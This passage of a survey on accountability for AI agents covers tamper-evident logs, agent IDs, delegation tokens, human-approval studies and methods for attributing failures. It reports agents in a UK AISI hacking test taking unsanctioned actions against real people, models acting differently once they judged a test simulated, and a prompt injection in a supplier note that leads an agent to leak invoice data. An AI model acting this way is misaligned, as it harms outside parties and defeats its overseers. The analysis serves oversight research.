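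The two designs also differ in how they deal with entries missing from the end of a log. As the four-entry example shows, replaying the hash chain cannot detect a shortened log unless someone has kept the latest hash or the number of entries elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, though they mention outside timestamping as an option for stronger systems. The draft has the system close each session with an overall hash and recommends storing that hash separately. According to Shaw, a later revision adds signed statements that the log is complete. Such a statement doesn't prove that every action produced an entry, but if it proved false, investigators would know which person or company to question.

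Some of the draft's legal claims need checking. It says the AI Act's logging duty starts in August 2026, but the EU had already postponed that date. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes, but the standard covers logging.

### What current tools record

Shaw reviews several current tools that lose records by design. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for applying access rules, keeps its decision log in memory before uploading it, and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. One gateway for language models lost audit data in production without anyone noticing at first. Another system sends its decision to the agent before writing the log entry, so a crash between the two steps leaves an action with no record.

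These choices are sensible because few companies want every agent to stop when the logging server is down. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) makes it an explicit principle that, by default, an error in the recorder of an agent's runs must never interrupt the agent. Oathpost also lets calls proceed during an outage by default, but it marks them as having run without a decision. Companies could choose the behavior separately for each tool. An agent could continue to look up opening hours without a log but wait before sending an email or making a payment.

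Protecting records against later changes is also uncommon. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes LangSmith and Langfuse, two products for monitoring agents, as keeping editable records without cryptographic protection. That description comes from the developer of a rival tool, but it fits the survey by Nian and colleagues, who found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they examined. Most of those approaches were research proposals, so the survey is weak evidence about commercial products.

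None of these works measured what commercial agents record in everyday use. Nian and colleagues write that their three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed systems, but they examined only open-source projects. Shaw tested a development version of one product. METR's check of OpenAI's transcripts comes closer to measuring real records, but it covered only one developer during one incident.

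Companies could supply much of the missing information themselves. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with a question for each of the five conditions and another about what happens when logs are missing. In their partly completed card for Aegis, they acknowledge that the records do not cover chains of delegation and that there is no built-in way to recover missing logs. Buyers could use such cards to compare products, but somebody would still have to test whether the answers were true.

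### Accountability without auditable records

Under Bovens's broader definition, the claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability is too strong. Australian officials could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach without having its transcripts, though they could not check much of what it told them.

Even under Nian and colleagues' narrower definition, the claim depends on thresholds for seven of the ten metrics, and they give no guidance on setting them. A company that chose its own thresholds could call a very poor log auditable.

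Their definition also requires the auditor to reach a verdict from the record alone, which excludes evidence that investigators normally use. In the email case, investigators could get the final text from R, ask employee B which version was on the screen, and ask the manager why one click was enough. A court can sometimes hold a company liable without any trace. But good records do not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. METR eventually had more than a thousand transcripts, but its agreement with OpenAI did not let it examine the company's own decisions.

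A weaker claim is easier to defend. Without auditable records, a regulator can demand an answer but often has no reliable way to check it. If employee B insists that the approved email contained nothing improper, the seven-line trace provides no evidence either way. If the approval entry included a fingerprint of the email's text, comparing it with R's copy would show whether B had approved the same text, but not whether B had read it.

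## Who authorised the action: identity, delegation and human approval

A fingerprint of the text would tie employee B to one version of the email, but it would not show who gave the agent its task. That is harder to establish when a second company is involved. Suppose employee A asks the company's agent to send R a statement of R's payments. An outside accounting firm keeps the payment records and runs its own agent. The company's agent passes the task to the firm's agent, which looks up the records and emails R a statement that includes another customer's payments.

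The company can reply that it asked only for R's payments, and the accounting firm can reply that it did what its client's agent requested. Each holds only its own part of the record. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren considers this problem typical when agents of different providers interact. To check both claims, an investigator needs to know which agent made the request, for whom, and with what permission.

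### Identifying the agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to what agents do, along with a card describing the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea in more detail, giving an ID to each "instance", roughly one session with one user. A model's name would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if their instructions differ or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

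The ID combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. It also contains or links to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or were started by it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. A user could also break the link by copying the text of one session into another by hand.

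The company's agent did not start the accounting agent, so links between parent and child instances may not connect the two. Each firm would have to store the other agent's ID with the request.

The recipient of an ID also has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed issuer created it, and that the agent presenting it didn't copy it from another agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures help. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, which is much better evidence than the "oai" tags on the requests to the US Department of Education. But the signature identifies OpenAI's agent, not the person using it, and an agent that has escaped its restrictions may not sign at all.

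Chan and colleagues accept that IDs can be stolen or inaccurate, and advise against relying on them as the only evidence in an investigation. They recommend limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Even a genuine ID does not show whether anyone authorised the agent's action.

### What a delegation token contains

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds that permission. Its design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar application read their flight bookings. It uses three tokens, small digital records that other computers can check.

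| Token | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about employee A | The identity provider, which signs it after A logs in |
| Agent ID token | The agent's identifier and, if useful, its abilities and limits | Employee A, who registers the agent with the identity provider |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do for A, until when, and how to revoke the permission | Employee A, who signs it |

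The delegation token also refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach A's permission to a different agent without detection. Before giving the agent access, the accounting firm checks the signatures, the expiry time and the permitted scope.

Employee A would probably describe that scope in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate this into exact rules for A to review. They prefer rules about resources, such as read-only access to certain columns of a dataset, because a computer can enforce them without interpreting what a task means. They acknowledge that a reviewer may miss a subtle error in the translation.

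When an agent hands work to another, the receiving agent translates the permission again, this time into the terms of its own database. Either the user or the first agent approves this version. If the first agent approves it, no person has seen the rules that the receiving agent actually applied. The receiving agent can then return a receipt listing its actions and the data it used, but this receipt comes from the side whose conduct is in dispute.

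### Narrowing the permission at each handover

More recent designs turn the handover itself into a signed token. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a valid chain has to start with a human user, the recipient of each token has to be the sender of the next, and every later token has to contain the hash of the one before. With invented permissions, the chain for R's statement could look like this:

```
token 0   employee A -> company's agent
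          read payments, email customers, issue refunds    until 17:00

token 1   company's agent -> accounting agent
          read payments, email R                           until 10:30
          includes H(token 0)
```

*AGENTCAP* (2026) requires each new token to stay within the limits of its parent. If σ0 is the set of actions in token 0 and σ1 the set in token 1, then:

σ1 ⊆ σ0

The company's agent can drop the permission to issue refunds, as it does here, but it cannot add a permission to change payment records. The delegating agent signs each handover. The accounting firm's software works back from token 1 to token 0, checking every signature and limit, and whether anyone has revoked a permission. If the company revokes token 0 at 10:10, token 1 stops being valid too.

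If employee A later denies having given the instruction, it matters who signed the start of the chain. In the design by South and colleagues, A signs it. In *AGENTCAP*, the software that applies the company's policies signs it with its own key, so the signature proves that the company's system issued the permission, which is weaker evidence that A gave the instruction.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an existing OAuth extension can record who acted for whom in a delegation chain, but doesn't reduce the permission at each step. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the receiving agent has to verify both the current request and the authority behind it. An accounting firm that checked only the latest signature would know that the company's agent had made the request, but not whether A had allowed the agent to make it.

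The checks add little delay. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tested a chain of this kind in a working system and measured 2.35 milliseconds of added time, or 0.086% of the total. The system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though Prakash designed both the protocol and the test. The larger obstacle is that both firms have to adopt a compatible format. According to Prakash, neither of two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other verified an agent's identity in March 2026.

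### What a valid chain leaves unproved

The disputed statement would pass every check in the example, because Token 1 allows the accounting agent to read payments and to email R, and the agent did both. *Bounded Agents* describes the same gap, where a token that permits reading documents and sending email does not forbid combining the two to send confidential data outside.

The company could restrict the token to R's payments, and a database sorted by customer could enforce that. A rule against revealing anything confidential would be much harder to enforce. Payments are an easier case because an amount and a payee define most of a payment in advance, whereas the text of an email usually doesn't exist yet when somebody tells an agent to write it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed permission includes a hash of the transaction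 and the system returns a receipt.

A token also shows only what an agent was allowed to do, not what it did. The accounting agent could hold a valid token and never use it, or reach the records with a password instead. Signing a record of the work afterwards helps, but Kainan and Hershman note in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that a signed record, like a hash chain, can still be false or incomplete.

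The limits are visible in the format for recording AI-written code created by Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog. Each record must name an accountable owner, but listing reviewers is optional, and owners and reviewers are identified only by a login or email address. In the sample record, the owner and the reviewer have the same address.

### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes recording how people and AI systems share a task. It argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many serious failures, because these arise when roles are unclear, oversight fails or nobody repairs a misunderstanding. Its minimum record has six parts:

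- transfers of authority;
- the system's declared role and the role it actually played;
- the points at which somebody could exercise oversight;
- attempts to repair a mistake;
- "grounding signals";
- who owned the final decision.

In studies of conversation, grounding is how the parties make sure they understand each other. In R's case, a grounding signal might be a question from the accounting agent about which payments to include. The record of roles would also show if the agent had taken on a job nobody had clearly assigned, such as writing and sending the email when the accounting firm had described it as a lookup tool.

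Some of these fields are hard to log automatically. Software can record that the accounting agent sent an email, but someone has to judge whether the email exceeded the agent's role and who "owned" the decision, and the two firms may disagree. The paper illustrates its record with an invented hiring process and with the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Neither example tests whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra fields.

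The paper considers ordinary logs insufficient for Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. This reading adds a lot to Article 12, which leaves most of the contents of logs open. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies instead on Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. It argues that a provider could satisfy the letter of the logging duty with a record that is useless as evidence of oversight. Article 14 is the more convincing legal basis because it at least concerns whether people can understand a system and stop it.

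### Who keeps which record

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI extends identity management to agents to track each one and establish who is accountable for it. It also asks organisations to define when agents need human approval, covering high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work of identifying agents and keeping records more precisely.

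| Party | Identity and authority | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Build the system that issues credentials and carries proof of who authorised the agent | Build logging of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and a way for users to inspect it |
| Deployer | Set identity policies, and renew credentials when the agent or model changes | Adapt the logging to the actual use, protect the logs and monitor them |
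| Whoever runs the coordinating layer | Keep human oversight coherent along the chain | Keep the records coherent across agents and organisations |

The coordinating layer is the software that assigns work to several agents and passes results between them. Having its operator join up the records makes sense when one company runs all the agents, but in R's case each firm runs its own agent and neither controls the other's log. The firms could agree by contract to use a common identifier and exchange records after a complaint, but neither Singapore document obliges them to, since both are guidance. Nugteren proposes that the level of detail in such records, and how long firms keep them, should depend on the risk.

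### When a logged approval shows judgement

A person could have stopped the statement before it went out. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a logged human decision to approve or reject an action is exactly the meaningful oversight that the AI Act envisages. Experiments and data from working reviewers give reasons to doubt this.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

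Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
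| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Office workers might do worse, since almost every request they see is harmless, which gives them less reason to stay alert.

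Who should be held accountable for a bad approval therefore depends partly on what the screen showed. If employee B saw only a short description, the person who designed the screen may be more accountable than B.

Habit weakens the evidence further. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

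The same reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think requests probably waited longer in a queue while people spent less time reading them. Response time is therefore poor evidence of careful review. Employee B could have spent those three minutes reading the email or doing something else.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found automatic approval in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. A log should at least record whether a person approved an action or a setting approved it automatically.

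*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists better evidence that human approval works: how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen displayed, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. It also suggests planting proposals with serious errors to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they can do harm. This is probably the most informative test of a reviewer, but it can't show what happened in a particular approval. For that, an investigator would look for a correction to the draft, a question about it, or a reason that fits the case.

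A careful reviewer also needs the means to act. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, say that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising a concern. An employee at R's supplier who saw only the finished statement, and not the accounting agent's database query, might have been unable to tell whose payments the statement included.

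### The people in the records

Better evidence of oversight means more detailed records of employees. Rejection rates, planted errors and samples of past decisions show whether B reads the emails, but they also involve monitoring B at work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identified the client organisation using its AI, but not the individual overseeing the AI. Recording the individual would have meant rebuilding part of the system, and might have conflicted with privacy.

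Chappidi and colleagues (2025) studied how keeping records for accountability affects organisations. According to the summary of their work in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), such records can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Resistance can also damage the evidence if staff move awkward discussions to unlogged channels.

The records also contain information about customers. Jenkins and colleagues, who report on a three-day workshop with 30 experts, describe a paradox of traceability, in which the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. A medical agent needs an audit trail because its mistakes can be catastrophic, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. EU data protection law requires data minimisation, which means holding only the personal data needed for a given purpose. But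 investigators rarely know in advance which details they will need, so they have a reason to keep everything.

Identifiers bring further risks. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could follow a person's agents across services. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking with cookies, and add that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), attackers could use IDs to single out agents and their users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when data passes between companies, they have no shared way to combine their evidence in response to a data breach or a person's request to see their data.

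More logging brings these costs without reliably producing more accountability. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a trace can be technically complete without giving anyone a way to question or correct the action it records. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which functions each described clearly.

| Function | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
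| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

The bottom rows understate what the documents contain, because another 40 described checks partially, for example by mentioning human review but not when it took place. One researcher did most of the coding, the sample was not representative, and many of the papers were about what agents can do, so complaints were largely outside their scope. The counts also cover only public material. They are fair evidence that people writing about agents pay more attention to traces than to remedies, but not that companies lack remedies.

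### Limiting what each party sees

Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, giving people access according to their role, and storing routine data for less time than evidence of an incident. They also recommend selective disclosure, revealing to each party only the facts it needs. South and colleagues describe digital credentials that can do this. The accounting firm could use one to verify that an authorised employee of its client had approved the request. It would not learn the employee's name, which the client would keep in case of a dispute. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity.

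These measures don't stop someone who obtains a name legitimately from passing it on, as Chan and colleagues admit. Selective disclosure controls what outsiders see, so it does little to protect employee B, whose own employer collects the data. Short retention periods and a rule against using oversight records to rate staff would protect B more.

Shi and DiFranzo propose different views of the same record for different readers, linked by a common identifier for the action. An auditor might see permissions and policy versions. A person affected by the action might need to know only what the agent did to them, on whose claimed authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected. R could use such a view to complain about the statement. The customer whose payments appeared in the statement has a stronger claim to such a view, but doesn't know that the statement exists, so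 one of the two firms would first have to notice the mistake and tell them.

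## Finding the cause in a trace: experiments on failures of several agents

If the company and the accounting firm pool their logs, they may have a complete record of R's statement: the company's request, the accounting agent's database query, the payments it returned and the email. An investigator must still decide which step caused R to see another customer's payments. Researchers have tested people and AI models on this task using transcripts, and both performed poorly. Rerunning the agents gives better evidence but requires extra resources.

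### Reading for the decisive error

The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. According to *DeFA* (2026), which describes a later method, it contains 184 transcripts of failed tasks from multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others generated by an algorithm. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. A language model then reads the transcript, in one of the three ways used in the watermarking test, and tries to identify the same agent and step. Du and Chen report that the best results in the original study were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

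Specialised methods have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how a mistake spreads through a run, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on both parts of the benchmark. The previous best method had identified the right agent in about 77% of cases in each part, but the right step in 52% of the transcripts from generated systems and only 29% of those from hand-designed ones. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on failures created by replaying runs and inserting faults, which beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

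Newer general models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a mid-sized Qwen model read transcripts step by step and picked the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Their developers' strongest models might do better.

Who&When's labels are also open to question because they come from people who judged the transcripts. A model's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with those people. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor with 12,326 failures, creates each one by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting one known error. But *DeFA* points out that some of these transcripts have several acceptable answers. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

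Letting an AI judge run code as well as read the trace can help, although the benefit depends on the model. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave some judges a working copy of the software environment, where they could execute code and repeat tests. The best one reached an agreement score of 0.833 with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators scored 0.929 with one another. However, the judges only had to sort failures into types, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, which is easier than finding the step that caused the failure.

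### Restarting the agent

Under the everyday test that lawyers call the but-for test, a step caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. A transcript records only what happened, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should show it by experiment. The investigator restores the agent at an intermediate point, changes only the suspected item in its history, and lets it continue.

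Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used many restarts to measure where a run goes wrong. They restarted coding agents from successive steps of failed runs and counted how often the agent went on to succeed. If h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, the measure is:

V(h_t) = probability of success when the agent continues from h_t

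The loss at a step is the fall in V from the step before. Suppose an agent starts a task with an 80% chance of success, still has 75% after step 5, has 20% after step 6, and then fails. Step 6 accounts for 55 of the 80 points lost, or about 69%, even if the first error message appeared only at step 15.

For one of their two agents, Shen and colleagues used 15,576 restarts to measure 47 failed runs, an average of 331 per run. They also had four AI judges read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. The judges named the step where the chance of success fell most in only 7 of their 188 answers. At about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the chance of success had not fallen. Two of the judges also found a mistake in eight out of ten runs that had succeeded.

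A human annotator with a software background did not clearly do better. The researchers measured the chance of success at ten of the annotator's labels, and at five of them it had not fallen.

The comparison is a little unfair to the judges because they were asked for the first mistake, not the most damaging one, and agents recover from many mistakes. But someone who wants the cause of a failure needs the damaging step. Restarting a failing agent at the measured point would also raise its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, according to estimates from the same data, while restarting it where a judge saw a mistake would bring no gain.

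The measured steps are uncertain too. Both sides of the largest drop got 32 or more restarts in only 13 of the 47 runs. In some runs the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Even with a complete record, no single step in those runs can properly be called the cause. Each run had only one agent, so the study does not test the harder case in which several agents pass mistakes to one another.

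### Why a rerun gives a spread of outcomes

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same point can end differently. This can happen even with the randomness turned off, because a server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change the output. Du and Chen get exact reruns only with fixed model weights and random seeds, and one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. With a commercial model that its developer hosts, investigators usually have to repeat the run many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

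Suppose they rerun the accounting agent 20 times with the company's original request and 20 times with a corrected one. The statement includes another customer's payments in 14 of the runs with the original request and 3 of the runs with the corrected one. The original request clearly raises the risk. But roughly three of those 14 statements would have been wrong even with the corrected request, and the counts don't show whether R's statement was one of them.

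A rerun also depends on how accurately the saved state reproduces the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and ran a fixed sequence of actions on them, with no AI model involved. The hashes of the copies matched, and in one test all five copies behaved identically for every state. Yet the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

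The saved files had left out only the current position in the list of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that, every difference disappeared. The differences never changed the final result in these tests, so they may often be harmless. But a company could rerun a disputed action five times, get the same answer each time, and still be wrong about what happened in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reports how closely its reruns match the original.

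Some runs cannot be repeated. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 recorded runs exactly, even though these were software tasks in sealed containers. An office agent's run is harder to repeat, because the customer database will have changed by the time anyone investigates. The model may also be unavailable, as METR's investigators found when OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

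### A safety test that went wrong

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

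In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, so the records had not settled the question. The timing matters because an agent that believes everything is an exercise has a different fault from one that knows it is attacking a stranger and carries on.

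AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had behaved as it did. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. These results are fairly strong evidence against the excuse that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. However, the replays cannot show what the agent took to be real in July, and a model may not believe what it is told in a test.

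Anthropic ran into that problem when it put two newer models through a simulated version of the scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Each time they took a harmful action, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Replaying an agent's situation may change how the agent treats it.

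The replays varied what the agents were told about the target. AISI's choices were also causes, since the agents could not have reached outsiders without internet access, and Axios notes that nobody had told them to stay off the internet. All of these are causes under the but-for test, which does not rank them.

### When either error would have been enough

In other cases the but-for test finds no cause. Suppose the company's agent mistakenly asked for the payments of two customers, R and S. The accounting agent separately failed to filter its database query by customer, so it retrieved everyone's payments. Either mistake alone would have put S's payments in R's statement.

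| Company's request | Accounting agent's query | S's payments disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes (what happened) |
| Correct | Wrong | Yes |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes |
| Correct | Correct | No |

Correcting only the request or only the query would not have prevented the disclosure, so neither mistake was a cause under the but-for test. Each firm could rerun its own agent without the mistake, get the same bad statement and declare itself innocent.

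The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that deals with such cases. In the later version that Du and Chen use, an investigator may change several events together while holding others fixed as they happened. A set of events is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome and no smaller part of the set would pass the same test. Here the two mistakes together are the cause, and each is part of it.

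Holding events fixed helps when a backup would have caused the same disclosure. Suppose that only the query was wrong, and that a scheduled job would have sent R the same statement at noon if the accounting agent had not sent it at ten. R would have received the data even without the ten o'clock email, so the email is not a cause under the but-for test. But the noon job did not actually send anything. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the email, R does not receive the data, so the email was a cause.

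Hana Chockler and Halpern added a way to grade causes. In the form that Du and Chen use, X is the set of events changed and W the set held fixed:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

For the two mistakes, X has two members and W has none, so each agent gets a grade of ½. These grades are not shares of a fixed total. If the disclosure had required both mistakes, correcting either one would have prevented it, and each agent would get a grade of 1.

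The definition does not specify which events investigators should include in their model. If they leave out the company's request and take its mistake as given, correcting the query no longer prevents the disclosure, so the query stops being a cause and its grade falls from ½ to zero. A complete record makes such omissions easier to notice, but investigators still have to decide what to include.

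### Audita: a signed record and a graded verdict

Du and Chen's system, Audita, combines this definition with a tamper-evident record. Each message between agents carries its sender's signature, the hashes of the earlier messages it responds to, and the effect the sender intends. A recorder regularly seals the messages into a hash chain, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can all hold the same seal. In R's case, the accounting agent's query would have to cite the company's request, so the firm could not easily deny later that it had acted on that request.

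After a harm, Audita traces these citations backwards and works out the causes in three steps:

1. It discards messages whose intended effect never reached the outcome.
2. It grades the remaining messages with the formula above. A missing message, such as a stop command that nobody sent, can count as a cause too.
3. It reruns the events without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a margin set in advance.

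The verdict then combines the grades with the elements of negligence, so it can include a finding that an agent breached a duty but that the breach did not change the outcome.

Du and Chen tested this on AI agents solving school mathematics problems together. One agent planned, three solved the problem, one combined the answers and one checked the result. Each method's score was the distance between the grades it reported and the correct ones, so lower is better.

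| Method | Error in assigning responsibility |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 0.589 |
| Removing one suspected cause at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over all combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's lead over Shapley values depended on the model the agents ran on. With the smallest model, Shapley values had a lower error (0.041) than Audita (0.111).

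A further test used simulated factory accidents, with structures drawn from 42 public records of accidents involving robots. Audita made no errors on the main set. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language models always named a culprit, even though their instructions offered "none" as an answer. An investigator who asks a language model who was to blame should therefore expect it to name someone even when nobody was at fault.

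The other scores need more caution because Du and Chen derived the correct grades from the same theory of causes and duties that Audita applies. A judge that can name only one culprit will inevitably score worse when the correct answer is ½ each. The tests show that Audita computes grades well under its own definition, but they don't show that a court or the people harmed would accept that definition.

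A reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 41% of cases on the old Who&When transcripts, which nobody can rerun. Ordinary language-model judges scored between 41% and 51%. Audita is therefore no better than these judges at identifying the agent from a transcript alone, and its advantage comes from the reruns and the signed record.

Du and Chen also prove that an attacker can't change the verdict by forging entries without a valid signature. If an attacker deletes evidence, Audita reports a range of possible grades rather than a single one, and identifies whose messages are missing. It never finds an agent culpable if that agent kept to its registered duties. These guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system, that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

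Few offices would meet the condition on recorded messages, because people also telephone each other and agents share databases. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita missed part of the responsibility (0.157 on its scale) but still blamed nobody wrongly. The exact method takes a second for about eight suspects, and the computing time doubles with each additional one. That is fast enough for an inquiry into one email, but it would be too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved some 700 agents.

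### A theorem that nobody can be held accountable

*The Accountability Horizon* goes further and argues that, in some systems, no fair division of responsibility exists whatever the records contain. Its theorem is about people and AI agents in a feedback loop, such as a trader who reacts to trading agents that in turn react to the trader. It sets four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

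- Nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to one.

The theorem also needs a measure of autonomy. For each AI agent, it multiplies the fraction of the agent's behaviour that lies outside human approval by the fraction of its beliefs that its supervisor cannot infer. Λ is the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop. According to the paper, no member of the loop can then foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of n members, the shares can add up to n(1 − Λ) at most. If this is less than one, the requirements contradict each other, which happens when:

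Λ > 1 − 1/n

In the paper's trading example, the smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is about 0.667. With Λ at 0.70, each member can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility and all three together 0.90, so nobody bears the remaining tenth. The paper concludes that audits and logs cannot solve this unless they also make the agents less autonomous. The autonomy figures are invented. A simulation of 3,000 random systems confirmed that the formulas are consistent with each other but, as the paper acknowledges, did not test whether they describe real systems.

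A critic would probably object first to the foreseeability limit. Suppose a driver takes a bend too fast, with a 2% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone. Under the second requirement, the driver can bear at most 2% of the responsibility, although no AI was involved. Most people would ask whether the driver should have foreseen that this could happen, and if so would not reduce the blame in proportion to the odds. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also treats foreseeability as a yes-or-no question, judged from the standpoint of a reasonably informed person. It assigns any remaining responsibility to institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap and failed to.

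The argument for the limit of 1 − Λ also has a gap, because it shows at most that members of the loop have little information about what the agents will do, not that they would give the outcome a low probability. If a trading loop loses money on nine days out of ten, the trader can foresee a loss with 90% confidence without predicting any single trade. A related formula in the paper's appendix includes how often the outcome normally occurs, but the theorem leaves this out.

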